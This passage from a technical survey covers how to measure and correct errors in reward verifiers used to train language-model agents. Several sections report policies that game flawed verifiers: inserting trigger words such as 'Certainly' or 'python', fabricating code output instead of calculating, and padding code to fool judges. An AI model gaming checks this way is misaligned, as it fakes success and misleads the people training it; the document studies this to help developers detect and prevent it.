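|---|---|---|---|
| Passive judge | 73.4% | 27.9% | 75.0% |
| Generated script | 75.9% | 25.9% | 78.1% |
| Google system, abstentions counted as failures | 79.5% | 13.9% | 71.3% |

The Google system halved the passive judge's false-positive rate but accepted slightly fewer correct runs. A developer could leave the unresolved runs out of training instead of giving them zero reward, which would avoid punishing correct runs that the verifier couldn't confirm. But the remaining runs would overrepresent tasks whose evidence is easy to access, and the policy would learn less from other tasks.

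Shi and colleagues turn evidence into a verdict more crudely. Their verifier lists the conditions for success, checks each one, and sets the reward to the share it could confirm. A reward above 0.8 counts as a success. An agent that misses one condition therefore fails if the verifier listed five but passes if it listed six, even if the missed condition was the point of the task. The verifier still reached 86.9% accuracy on their 321 runs, and an agent trained on its rewards solved 34.0% of OSWorld tasks.

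### Clicking through a web page

The Qwen team faced a similar problem with policies that build web pages. Suppose a policy writes a page that calculates the price of an order, applying a discounted price of €42.50 for 250 parts or more. A screenshot can show the form and the button, but not whether the button works.

*The Verification Horizon* starts with a static judge that divides each task into a checklist, averaging 25.9 items across 671 tasks. About 38% of the items concern functionality, and the rest cover content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The judge reads the source code and several screenshots, including one taken after a program has opened hidden menus and tabs, and scores each item from 0 to 10. It has to infer from the code what happens when someone fills in a form or moves between pages, and can easily be wrong.

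The team's interactive judge tries the page out:

1. A program collects information about the page, such as its buttons and the keys it responds to. A model turns the user's request into a list of critical requirements and details.
2. A planner writes the whole list of actions in advance, such as "enter 400, then click Calculate".
3. A browser carries out the actions and records screenshots, changes to the page and error messages.
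4. The judge scores selected frames of the recording against the list, with the source code alongside.

On the order page, the recording would show whether the total comes to €17,000.

Planning everything in advance saves computation and prevents one bad decision from leading to another. But the planner can't adapt to what happens. If the page asks the user to accept cookies before it shows the form, every later click may miss, and the judge could fail a page that works. The judge can also miss faults that the plan never triggers, such as a discount that starts at 251 parts.

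Policies trained against static judges padded their code. The team says the interactive judge prevented this by rewarding what the page does instead of what the code looks like. That is probably the main reason, but this judge still reads the code, so padding may still raise its scores.

In another experiment, a Qwen model wrote four versions of each page, and the team fine-tuned it on versions selected by the interactive judge. The model's score on a human-rated benchmark rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated one rose from 1509 to 1545. The team didn't also try selecting versions with a static judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from letting the judge click through the pages.

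The 36-point gain in the automated rating is also only slightly larger than the noise. The team repeated parts of the evaluation five times for each of two models, and the ratings varied by up to 30 points. Giving the planner the checklist raised both models' average ratings by about 15 points, presumably because it led to more relevant clicks. These ratings are averages over 300 tasks. Reinforcement learning depends on scores for single pages, which must vary more.

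### What inspection costs and what it can change

An active verifier adds a second agent run to every rollout. VAGEN took 15.3 steps on average to check the 7B agent's work. Cui and colleagues trained this agent with 16 rollouts for each of 6,000 tasks, so checking all 96,000 rollouts would take about 1.5 million steps at that rate. The computers also must stay in their final state until the verifier finishes, which delays the next rollouts.

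Looking at every screenshot also takes compute. On runs by the stronger agent, VAGEN examined 11.9 images on average, compared with 14.1 for a passive judge that looked at up to 15 screenshots per run and 24.2 for ProRe. However, VAGEN used more output tokens than the passive judge, 1,218 against 832. Much of the saving comes from VAGEN's early stages, which take little compute and often make it unnecessary to inspect the computer.

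Inspection can also change the state the verifier is supposed to judge. Suppose the agent types the right prices into the invoice record but doesn't save them. When the verifier tries to open another page, a prompt to save the changes appears, and the verifier clicks "yes". The database is now correct, so the verifier rewards the agent even though the agent never saved the prices.

Whether the developer notices such a change depends on when the trusted check runs. Shi and colleagues run the task's script after their verifier has finished, because live desktops can change over time and they want the label to describe what the verifier saw. In the invoice example, the script would also find the correct prices, so the false positive would count as agreement. *VeriCUA* records the outcome before probing begins, so it would count the same verdict as an error. Running the script before and after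 inspection would show how often the verifier changes the outcome.

Prompts can reduce the risk. *VeriCUA* instructs its Probe not to save, edit or delete anything. Cui and colleagues give their verifier a similar rule for repeated checks and have a second model look for actions that break it. They also recommend running the verifier in an isolated environment with few permissions, because a model with shell access could delete files by accident. Some changes are hard to avoid even with such a rule, since opening an email can mark it as read.

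In their tests, such changes rarely seemed to matter. They ran the verifier several times on the same computer without restoring it and took a majority vote, which improved accuracy. Results were only slightly worse without the read-only rule. The limit of one attempt per final state in *VeriCUA* may therefore be less strict than it appears. When the evidence is in saved files or settings, a read-only verifier could perhaps make several attempts on the same state for the developer to compare directly. Unsaved edits and open dialogs would still need the single-attempt method, because a few clicks can destroy the evidence.

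## Measuring how often the verifier is wrong

Tests of active verifiers often produce a single agreement figure, such as the 81.4% for *VeriCUA*'s trained judge. This figure combines false positives and false negatives, and it depends on how often the policy succeeds. A developer therefore needs to measure the false positive and false negative rates separately, on rollouts from the policy being trained.

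### Estimating both error rates

Labelling every rollout takes too much work, and a plain random sample spends most of its labels on whichever verdict is more common. It is more efficient to sample the two verdicts separately:

1. Run the verifier on a large set of recent rollouts and count how many it accepts and rejects.
2. Draw one random sample from the accepted rollouts and another from the rejected ones.
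3. Get a *trusted label* for each sampled rollout, meaning a correctness label from a source more reliable than the verifier. Human labellers shouldn't see the verdict.
4. Scale each sample up to the size of the group it came from.
5. Compute the two error rates, with intervals.
6. Repeat with new rollouts as the policy changes.

Suppose a verifier accepts 115 of 1,000 rollouts. The developer labels 100 accepted and 100 rejected rollouts, and finds that 39 of the accepted ones are wrong and 3 of the rejected ones are right.

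| Verdict and trusted label | In the sample of 100 | Estimate for all 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, right | 61 | 70.15 |
| Accepted, wrong | 39 | 44.85 |
| Rejected, right | 3 | 26.55 |
| Rejected, wrong | 97 | 858.45 |

These estimates give the false-positive rate (FPR) and the false-negative rate (FNR):

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{44.85}{44.85+858.45} \approx 5\%, \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{26.55}{26.55+70.15} \approx 27\%$$

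A developer who skipped the scaling would divide 39 by 136 and 3 by 64 and get 29% and 5%, almost the reverse of the correct rates.

Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, 39% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong, because the policy fails about 903 times in 1,000. If half of the rollouts were correct and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, only about 6% of the rewarded ones would be wrong.

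*Youden's J* is one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong rollouts equally often. Here it is about 0.68.

Published audits don't always distinguish these quantities. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a model to find counterexamples to false theorems, with a short program to check each one. One author labelled 101 accepted and 76 rejected outputs and found two wrong verdicts in each group. The paper calls 2 out of 101 a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%, but this is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The verifier's error rates also depend on what share of outputs it accepts. The same labels imply a false-negative rate of 2.6% if it accepts half of them and 19% if it accepts one in ten.

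### How far to trust the estimates

The false-negative rate of 27% is based on only three rollouts, the ones found to be right in a sample of 100 rejected rollouts. The exact 95% interval for the share of rejected rollouts that are right is about 0.6% to 8.5%. Across 885 rejected rollouts, that gives a false-negative rate between roughly 7% and 52%. The uncertainty in the 39 wrong acceptances matters much less, since it gives a false-positive rate between about 4% and 6%. Further labels should therefore go to rejected rollouts. If the developer labelled 400 of them and found 12 right, the range for the false-negative rate would narrow to about 16% to 40%.

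These ranges account only for chance in which examples were sampled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating which sources of randomness an interval covers, such as the choice of labelled examples or variation between repeated runs of the judge.

The intervals also assume that each label is independent, which is unlikely if many rollouts come from the same task. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors in the same group. At that level, eight rollouts of one task carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones:

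$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

A hundred labels from a dozen or so complete groups would be only about as informative as 21 independent labels. Xin notes that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation, but a confidence interval that treats the labels as independent is too narrow whatever the cause. The developer can label one rollout per task, or compute the interval by repeatedly resampling whole tasks.

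Mistakes in the trusted labels matter most for rollouts the verifier rejected. If labellers mark 2% of wrong rollouts as correct, about two of the three apparent false negatives are labelling errors. A second labeller should check those three and some cases where the first labeller agreed with the verifier, because checking only the three could remove apparent errors but not find missed ones.

### When several checks must all pass

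Small error rates add up when a verifier applies many checks. Suppose a rollout must pass ten checks, and each independently rejects 2% of correct rollouts. A correct rollout then passes all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the verifier rejects about 18% of correct rollouts. To keep the total at 2%, each check could reject only about 0.2%.

If a rollout must pass ten checks and each check wrongly fails 2% of correct rollouts, the share of correct rollouts the verifier rejects depends on how much these errors overlap. It rejects 2% if all ten checks fail on the same rollouts, for example because of an unreadable date, and 20% if no two checks fail on the same rollout.

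Extra checks don't reduce false positives nearly as fast. Suppose each of ten checks misses 10% of violations of its own condition. A rollout that breaks only one condition has only one check designed to catch it, and that check misses it 10% of the time. The other nine would reject it only by mistake, so the ten miss rates can't be multiplied together. Those mistaken rejections reduce the share of such rollouts that the verifier accepts from 10% to about 8%.

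### Verifier fuzzing

Random samples say little about rare errors, and before training there may be no rollouts to sample. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, published in June, proposes *fuzzing* the verifier, which means feeding it many deliberately altered outputs to find the ones it handles wrongly. The procedure has five stages:

1. Define tasks with known answers.
2. Generate near-misses for each task, sorted by the kind of mistake.
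3. Run a permissive and a strict version of the verifier on every output.
4. Save each verdict.
5. Analyse the saved verdicts, starting with outputs that only the permissive version accepted.

For the agreed price in the invoice task, a permissive verifier might accept any answer containing the number 42.5, while a strict one requires the text "Final answer: 42.50". They would disagree on "Large orders cost 42.50. Final answer: 44.50", which the permissive verifier wrongly accepts, and on "Final answer: 42.5", which the strict one wrongly rejects. Someone has to inspect the disagreements to decide which verifier to change. Comparing the two won't reveal mistakes they both make.

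Ray tested the method on arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls and short Python functions, with ten random selections of cases for each.

| Type of output | Wrong outputs per selection | Accepted by permissive version | Accepted by strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 87% | 0% |
| Python functions | 100 | 56% | 0% |

Ray planted the bugs in the permissive versions, so the high percentages don't estimate the error rates of real verifiers. The sets of tool calls and Python functions also contained no correct outputs, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 0% on them too. A separate test used 20 programs, four of them correct. A verifier with only visible tests, which also accepted printed text as an answer, passed all 16 wrong programs, while one with hidden tests rejected them all. Both accepted the four correct programs.

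Adding checks one at a time showed which ones reduced false positives. For tool calls, a verifier that looked only for the required fields accepted 87% of wrong outputs. Checking the tool's name lowered this to 75%, and checking the argument values lowered it to 37%. Rules against extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text eliminated the remaining false positives. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut false positives from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, but a tighter numerical tolerance then eliminated the rest.

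Ray also ran three verifiers built on existing open-source software. Math-Verify, a widely used answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but lacked the marked final answer that Ray required, so a developer with looser requirements might not count these acceptances as errors. A checker based on SymPy, an algebra program, accepted none of the 60. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers, so the SymPy checker's strictness did not make it reject any correct answers in these cases, although Ray describes its lower overall acceptance rate as a drawback of strictness.

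The third, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so its false-positive rate of zero is no evidence that it can detect a wrong one. Developers should report *coverage*, the share of outputs on which the verifier returns a verdict, alongside the error rates.

A strict version is unnecessary if the way an answer was altered settles the correct verdict. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that either preserved or changed their mathematical meaning. Four verifier configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. For Math-Verify's default configuration, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Another verifier reached a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites but judged all of those correctly, so its developer would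 need to fix crashes rather than its comparison rule.

The same verifier accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was 10,000 or larger, and none when it was smaller, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. For example, it would accept €17,001 for an order total of €17,000. Its overall false-positive rate on off-by-one answers was 16%, but that figure depends on the mix of large and small numbers in the test. Fuzzing is good at finding this kind of pattern, but the developer still has to sample the policy's own rollouts to learn how often the pattern matters in training.

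### Why accuracy on a fixed set can mislead

A verifier's error rate depends on the outputs it checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

The outputs also change as the policy improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B (its false-positive rate) but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Weak models' wrong solutions often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which was harder to detect.

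Accuracy can improve while this happens. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from both models, the weak model solves 20% of problems, and the strong one solves 80%.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 20% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 32% | 83% |
| Judge's accuracy | 73% | 79% |
| Youden's J | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The judge has become nearly useless at catching errors, but its accuracy has risen because there are fewer errors to catch.

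Harder problems also produced more false negatives. Judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they rejected correct solutions when their own were wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this mistake in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems. A policy that moves on to harder tasks could therefore face more errors of both kinds.

This evidence compares different models rather than tracking one policy during training, and the judges had no reference answers. So Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that verifiers with reference answers drift in the same way. They do cite direct evidence of drift in a training run that used the policy's own majority answer as the answer key. In that run, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

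Old error rates can also distort estimates of progress. A developer can estimate the share of rollouts that are correct from the share accepted:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

In the worked example, the estimated share of correct rollouts is (0.115 − 0.05) / 0.68, or about 10%. Suppose the verifier later accepts 30% of rollouts. The old error rates would give an estimate of 37% correct, but if the false-positive rate has risen to 15%, the true figure is 26%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct a judge's scores using human-labelled examples, with intervals that include the uncertainty in the error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adds that one set of labelled examples may not suit every model, and a policy late in training is in effect a different model from the one at the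 start.

### Separating verifier errors from environment failures

A correct rollout can also fail because a server was down or a test depends on timing. The policy then gets zero reward, just as it would for a verifier error, but the fix is different. Running the verifier again on the same finished work helps tell the causes apart.

| Result of rerunning | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
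| The verdict varies between identical runs | An unstable test or environment | Repair the task or leave it out |
| The verdict changes only with the machine, network or software version | The conditions of the run | Fix the conditions and record them |
| The verdict never changes, but the trusted label disagrees | The verifier or its answer key | Count it as a verifier error |

In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran 1,929 recorded evaluations of a coding agent that modifies its own code, three times each with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core. Only two gave varying verdicts under normal conditions. Another 23 gave the same verdict in all six runs, so repetition on one machine would have made them look stable, but they disagreed with the original record. Nine of the 23 had tests that needed a web page the isolated copies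 couldn't reach, and seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The researchers couldn't explain the last seven disagreements, which disappeared when they reran those evaluations on a second machine.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) admits a coding task to training only if its reference solution gets identical results in three separate environments, with the tests in shuffled order. But three runs often miss tests that fail only occasionally. A test that fails at random 5% of the time would pass all three runs 86% of the time.

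The error rate is also uncertain when no errors are observed. Ding and colleagues switched off network access and reran 281 accepted patches, and all were accepted again. But the change could affect only 59 of them, since the others ran under identical conditions both times. With no errors in $n$ independent cases, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 4.95% for 59 patches. Lowering the limit to 3% would require 99 such patches. The 59 patches also came from only 25 tasks, so they may not be independent.

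Before training, a developer can at least run UI-Mate's minimum test on the reference solution and an empty one, under the exact conditions of the training run. In *Sandman*, Amazon researchers Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 15 of 500 reference patches in SWE-bench Verified got different verdicts under different conditions, 11 of them when the network was blocked. Their system runs this check on every task and also measures settings such as memory, processor limits and time zone.

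An environment can work for the reference solution but not for others. Ding and colleagues selected 11 tasks whose reference fix updates a software package, and supplied only the packages that fix needs. The reference fixes passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 other accepted patches failed because they needed different versions. All six passed once those versions were available. The researchers chose the tasks to expose this problem, so the result doesn't show how common it is.

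Retries need a strict rule as well. *Sandman* retries recognised infrastructure failures and discards the rollout if it still gets no verdict, but it scores a failed test as zero. Retrying every rejection until it passes would create false positives. A wrong patch with a 10% chance of passing an unstable test would have a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

### A checklist for reporting

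Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, they recommend that researchers report the following:

- The verifier's name, version, answer-extraction settings and coverage, whether it judges whole answers or parts of them, and any limit on output length. If a different grader produced the final scores, describe it separately.
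- Both error rates, or J with an interval, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Say whether errors are random or follow a pattern, and test false positives and false negatives separately. For judges, add the results of adversarial tests and the share of invalid responses.
- A trusted reward alongside the training reward, scores for both the final and the best checkpoint, and results from several random seeds or a measure of their spread. Give the share of tasks solved in one attempt and in several. Don't treat the randomness of the policy's outputs as a sign that training is healthy.
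- Results for more than one model family, and for comparison runs that reward random answers or correct formatting alone. Use benchmarks newer than the model, test for memorised questions, and break results down by problem and category.
- If the policy's own answers supply the key, the accuracy of the resulting rewards as well as of the key. A wrong key can still give correct rewards when it rejects answers that are also wrong.
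- An audit of the reference answers. If the policy first learned from another model's outputs, filter those by true correctness. Release the verdicts and code.

Reporting J alone is not enough, because swapping the two error rates in the worked example leaves J at 0.68 but raises the share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong from 39% to 73%. The checklist also has no item for rerunning the verifier, so developers who train agents should add how often they reran it, under what conditions, and how many verdicts changed.

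## Training with a verifier that makes mistakes

A developer can't judge from error rates alone whether a verifier is good enough for training. In one experiment, a policy learned almost as well as usual when about a fifth of its groups of rollouts received reversed rewards. In another, a policy lost nearly all its accuracy because the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python".

### Why random errors weaken the signal

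Suppose a rollout earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. A correct rollout then earns 1 − FNR on average, where FNR is the false-negative rate. A wrong one earns FPR, the false-positive rate. The difference is Youden's J:

$$J = (1 - \text{FNR}) - \text{FPR}$$

Let J be the average reward for a correct rollout minus the average reward for a wrong one. J is 1 with a perfect verifier, so verifier errors scale the learning signal by J. If the false-positive rate is 10% and the false-negative rate is 20%, a correct rollout gets an average reward of 0.8, a wrong one gets 0.1, and J is 0.7.

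This derivation assumes that the verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the rollout is correct. Every wrong rollout is then equally likely to be accepted, so the policy can't gain by preferring one kind of wrong answer to another. Researchers call such errors *random*. Errors are *systematic* if their chance also depends on something else about the task or rollout, such as the wording of the answer.

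GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts is then J/σ. Errors change σ as well as J, so two verifiers with the same J can give signals of different strength. The table compares two verifiers with a J of 0.7, assuming large groups.

| Share of rollouts that are correct | Gap with a perfect verifier | Gap with 30% false negatives only | Gap with 30% false positives only |
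|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.45 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.45 | 2.74 |

On hard tasks, false positives weaken the signal much more than false negatives do, because wrong rollouts far outnumber correct ones. On easy tasks, false negatives do more harm.

### The prediction for J above, at and below zero

*Rate or Fate?* follows the share of wrong rollouts on one task, $p$, as training proceeds:

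$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate. The factors $p$ and $1-p$ appear because the policy needs both right and wrong rollouts to compare, and because a probability near 0 or 1 responds little to an update. All the other factors are positive while the policy produces both kinds, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong rollouts eventually disappear. The errors affect the rate of learning but not its "fate".
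- If J is zero, the updates have no average direction.
- If J is below zero, wrong rollouts take over.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Slower learning can still leave a worse model when training has to stop. According to the same analysis, doubling the training time late in a run cuts the model's remaining errors to a quarter if the verifier makes no false negatives, but only to half if it makes some. In the Python experiment, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 after training with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. This order fits the table above, since the policy failed most of the tasks.

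The equation also leaves out GRPO's penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Gupta and Joshi note that with this penalty, training settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so a longer run may never close the gap.

### How much random noise a policy can tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested several patterns of random error. They trained models on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three tests, and rewarded each rollout for the share of tests it passed. They reversed some test results during training, then used the correct results to score the trained policies on 90 other problems.

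The paper's main experiment reversed all the results in a group of rollouts at once. With correct rewards, Qwen3 8B averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations. Reversing 5% to 20% of groups changed that average by less than one point, reversing 30% lowered it by about two points, and reversing 40% lowered it much more. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the paper doesn't claim a safe threshold.

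The pattern of errors mattered even when the rate stayed at 10%. The table gives the reward at the end of training.

| Results reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every rollout in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

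Most of these figures come from one or two runs, so small differences mean little. But both models did better when the errors affected whole groups than when they affected individual rollouts.

The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. If the verifier reverses every reward in a group, every advantage changes sign. When this happens to 10% of groups, the average update keeps its direction but has 80% of its normal size. A group of eight wrong rollouts contributes nothing to the update, reversed or not, because its rewards are all equal. If the verifier instead reverses each rollout's reward independently with 10% probability, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight wrong rollouts will pass and be reinforced. J is 0.8 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

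The noise in this experiment is easier to tolerate than many real errors for two reasons. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed rewards in one pass through the data probably had correct ones in the next, whereas a wrong answer key would repeat its mistake every time. They also never reversed the penalty for failing to produce a code block, so the policy could learn the right format even in the noisiest runs.

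Results were less reassuring when Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30B judge, the policy finished at 0.869. With a 4B judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the results accepted by the smaller judge were wrong. Each judge was used in only one run, so this is weak evidence about the effect of judge size, but it shows that not every imperfect verifier is "good enough".

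### When the policy can repeat an error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random verifier errors with systematic ones by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. A program can mark these sums perfectly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time and track the policy's true accuracy. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each model solved in one attempt after training.

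| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
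| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The last two verifiers have the same flaw with different trigger words, but training plateaued with "Certainly" and collapsed with "python". The policy exploited "Certainly" by putting it in front of mostly sound reasoning. Once nearly every rollout contained the word, the verifier accepted them all, which left no differences in reward to learn from. The policy exploited "python" by writing code that was never run and making up the output instead of doing the calculation.

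The researchers measured this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of rollouts that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage each would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that rollouts with the trigger are better than average. The researchers trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, and four of them illustrate the pattern.

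| Trigger phrase | Share of rollouts before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The policy that learned the trigger "reason step by" kept repeating the prompt instead of answering. The trigger "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and the policy learned to solve the problems without it. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to plateaus.

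J can't predict this because the errors break its main assumption. Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts are correct, and 10 of the 80 wrong ones contain the trigger. The verifier accepts all 30, so its false-positive rate is 12.5% and J is 0.875, which should mean fast learning. But GRPO gives the 10 rollouts with the trigger the same advantage as the 20 correct ones, about +1.53 in a large group. The trigger is probably also easier to learn than correct answers, which differ from problem to problem, because the same phrase works on every problem. As more rollouts contain the trigger, the false-positive rate approaches 1 and J approaches 0.

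A verifier that makes fewer errors at first can still train a worse model. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near-misses on only one side of the right answer, it initially made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides, but both models did worse. The one-sided version probably taught the models to give answers that were too high or too low.

The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit the trigger at all. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the flaw didn't exist.

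Systematic false negatives did much less damage to accuracy, but could change a model's behaviour in other ways. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models improved at the sums after a delay. A developer who checked only accuracy wouldn't notice that the model had stopped answering normally in English.

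### Reconciling the experiments

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the damage from verifier errors depends mostly on whether the policy can find an error and repeat it. Within each kind of error, repeatable or not, the error rate mainly affects how large the damage is.

| Kind of error | Example | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Occasional reversed rewards | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final score |
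| Systematic, and the policy can trigger it | A judge that approves a stock phrase | Plateau or collapse |
| Systematic, but the policy can't exploit it | A wrong answer key | A gradual loss of accuracy, or no effect |

The experiment with weak tests mentioned earlier belongs in the last row. MBPP's original tests accepted about 15% of the programs from an untrained model that a larger test suite rejected, though inspection showed that only about half of these were actually wrong. Training on the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. False positives didn't become more common over 800 steps, probably because each set of tests missed a different mistake, so the policy had no single trick to learn.

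Judges often have flaws that a policy can exploit on every task. In one study in the survey, a policy came to produce "Thought Process:", a phrase that its judge accepted, in 94% of its outputs. In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The training collapse that the GLM-V team saw on image tasks also fits this pattern, because the policy found shortcuts that fooled weak verifiers.

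Wrong answer keys cause a steadier loss. When researchers replaced correct keys with a model's own wrong answers, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. The policy can't affect which questions have wrong keys, but it still learns from those keys.

The same noise can affect models differently. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 when trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, even though a J of 0.4 should have allowed it to learn. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Some of that loss may have come from leaving out GRPO's limit on the size of each update.

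Completely random rewards have a J of zero, yet one study found that they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already been trained on the benchmark problems, since it could reconstruct over half of them from the first 60% of their text. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a verifier works.

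Gupta and Joshi's explanation fits most of these results, but it is more useful after training than before. Developers often don't learn that a policy can exploit an error until it does. They can get some warning by estimating conditional advantage from the starting policy's rollouts, but this requires a suspected trigger and trusted labels. The policy may also later find a trigger that was too rare to appear in those rollouts.

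### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and the developer knows their rates, simple arithmetic can undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Let $r$ be 1 if the verifier accepts a rollout and 0 if it rejects it. The *backward correction* replaces the reward with

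$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies each rollout's contribution to the update by

$$w = \begin{cases} \text{FNR} & \text{if the verifier accepts the rollout} \\ \text{FNR} - 1 & \text{if it rejects the rollout} \end{cases}$$

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the values are as follows.

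| | Uncorrected | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted rollout | 1 | 1.29 | 0.2 |
| Rejected rollout | 0 | −0.14 | −0.8 |
| Average for correct rollouts | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Average for wrong rollouts | 0.1 | 0 | −0.7 |

For example, the verifier accepts a correct rollout 80% of the time, so a correct rollout's average reward after the backward correction is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1. The backward correction restores the averages that a perfect verifier would give. The forward correction leaves a difference of only J between the averages for correct and incorrect rollouts, but the average update still points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier.

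The backward correction becomes unstable when J is small. If both error rates are 45%, an accepted rollout gets a reward of 5.5 and a rejected one gets −4.5, so chance errors cause large swings. The forward correction avoids this because it doesn't divide by J. In tests, it was also less sensitive to wrong estimates of the error rates.

Neither correction works with ordinary GRPO, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and so turns 1.29 and −0.14 into the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use a fixed or slowly changing scale.

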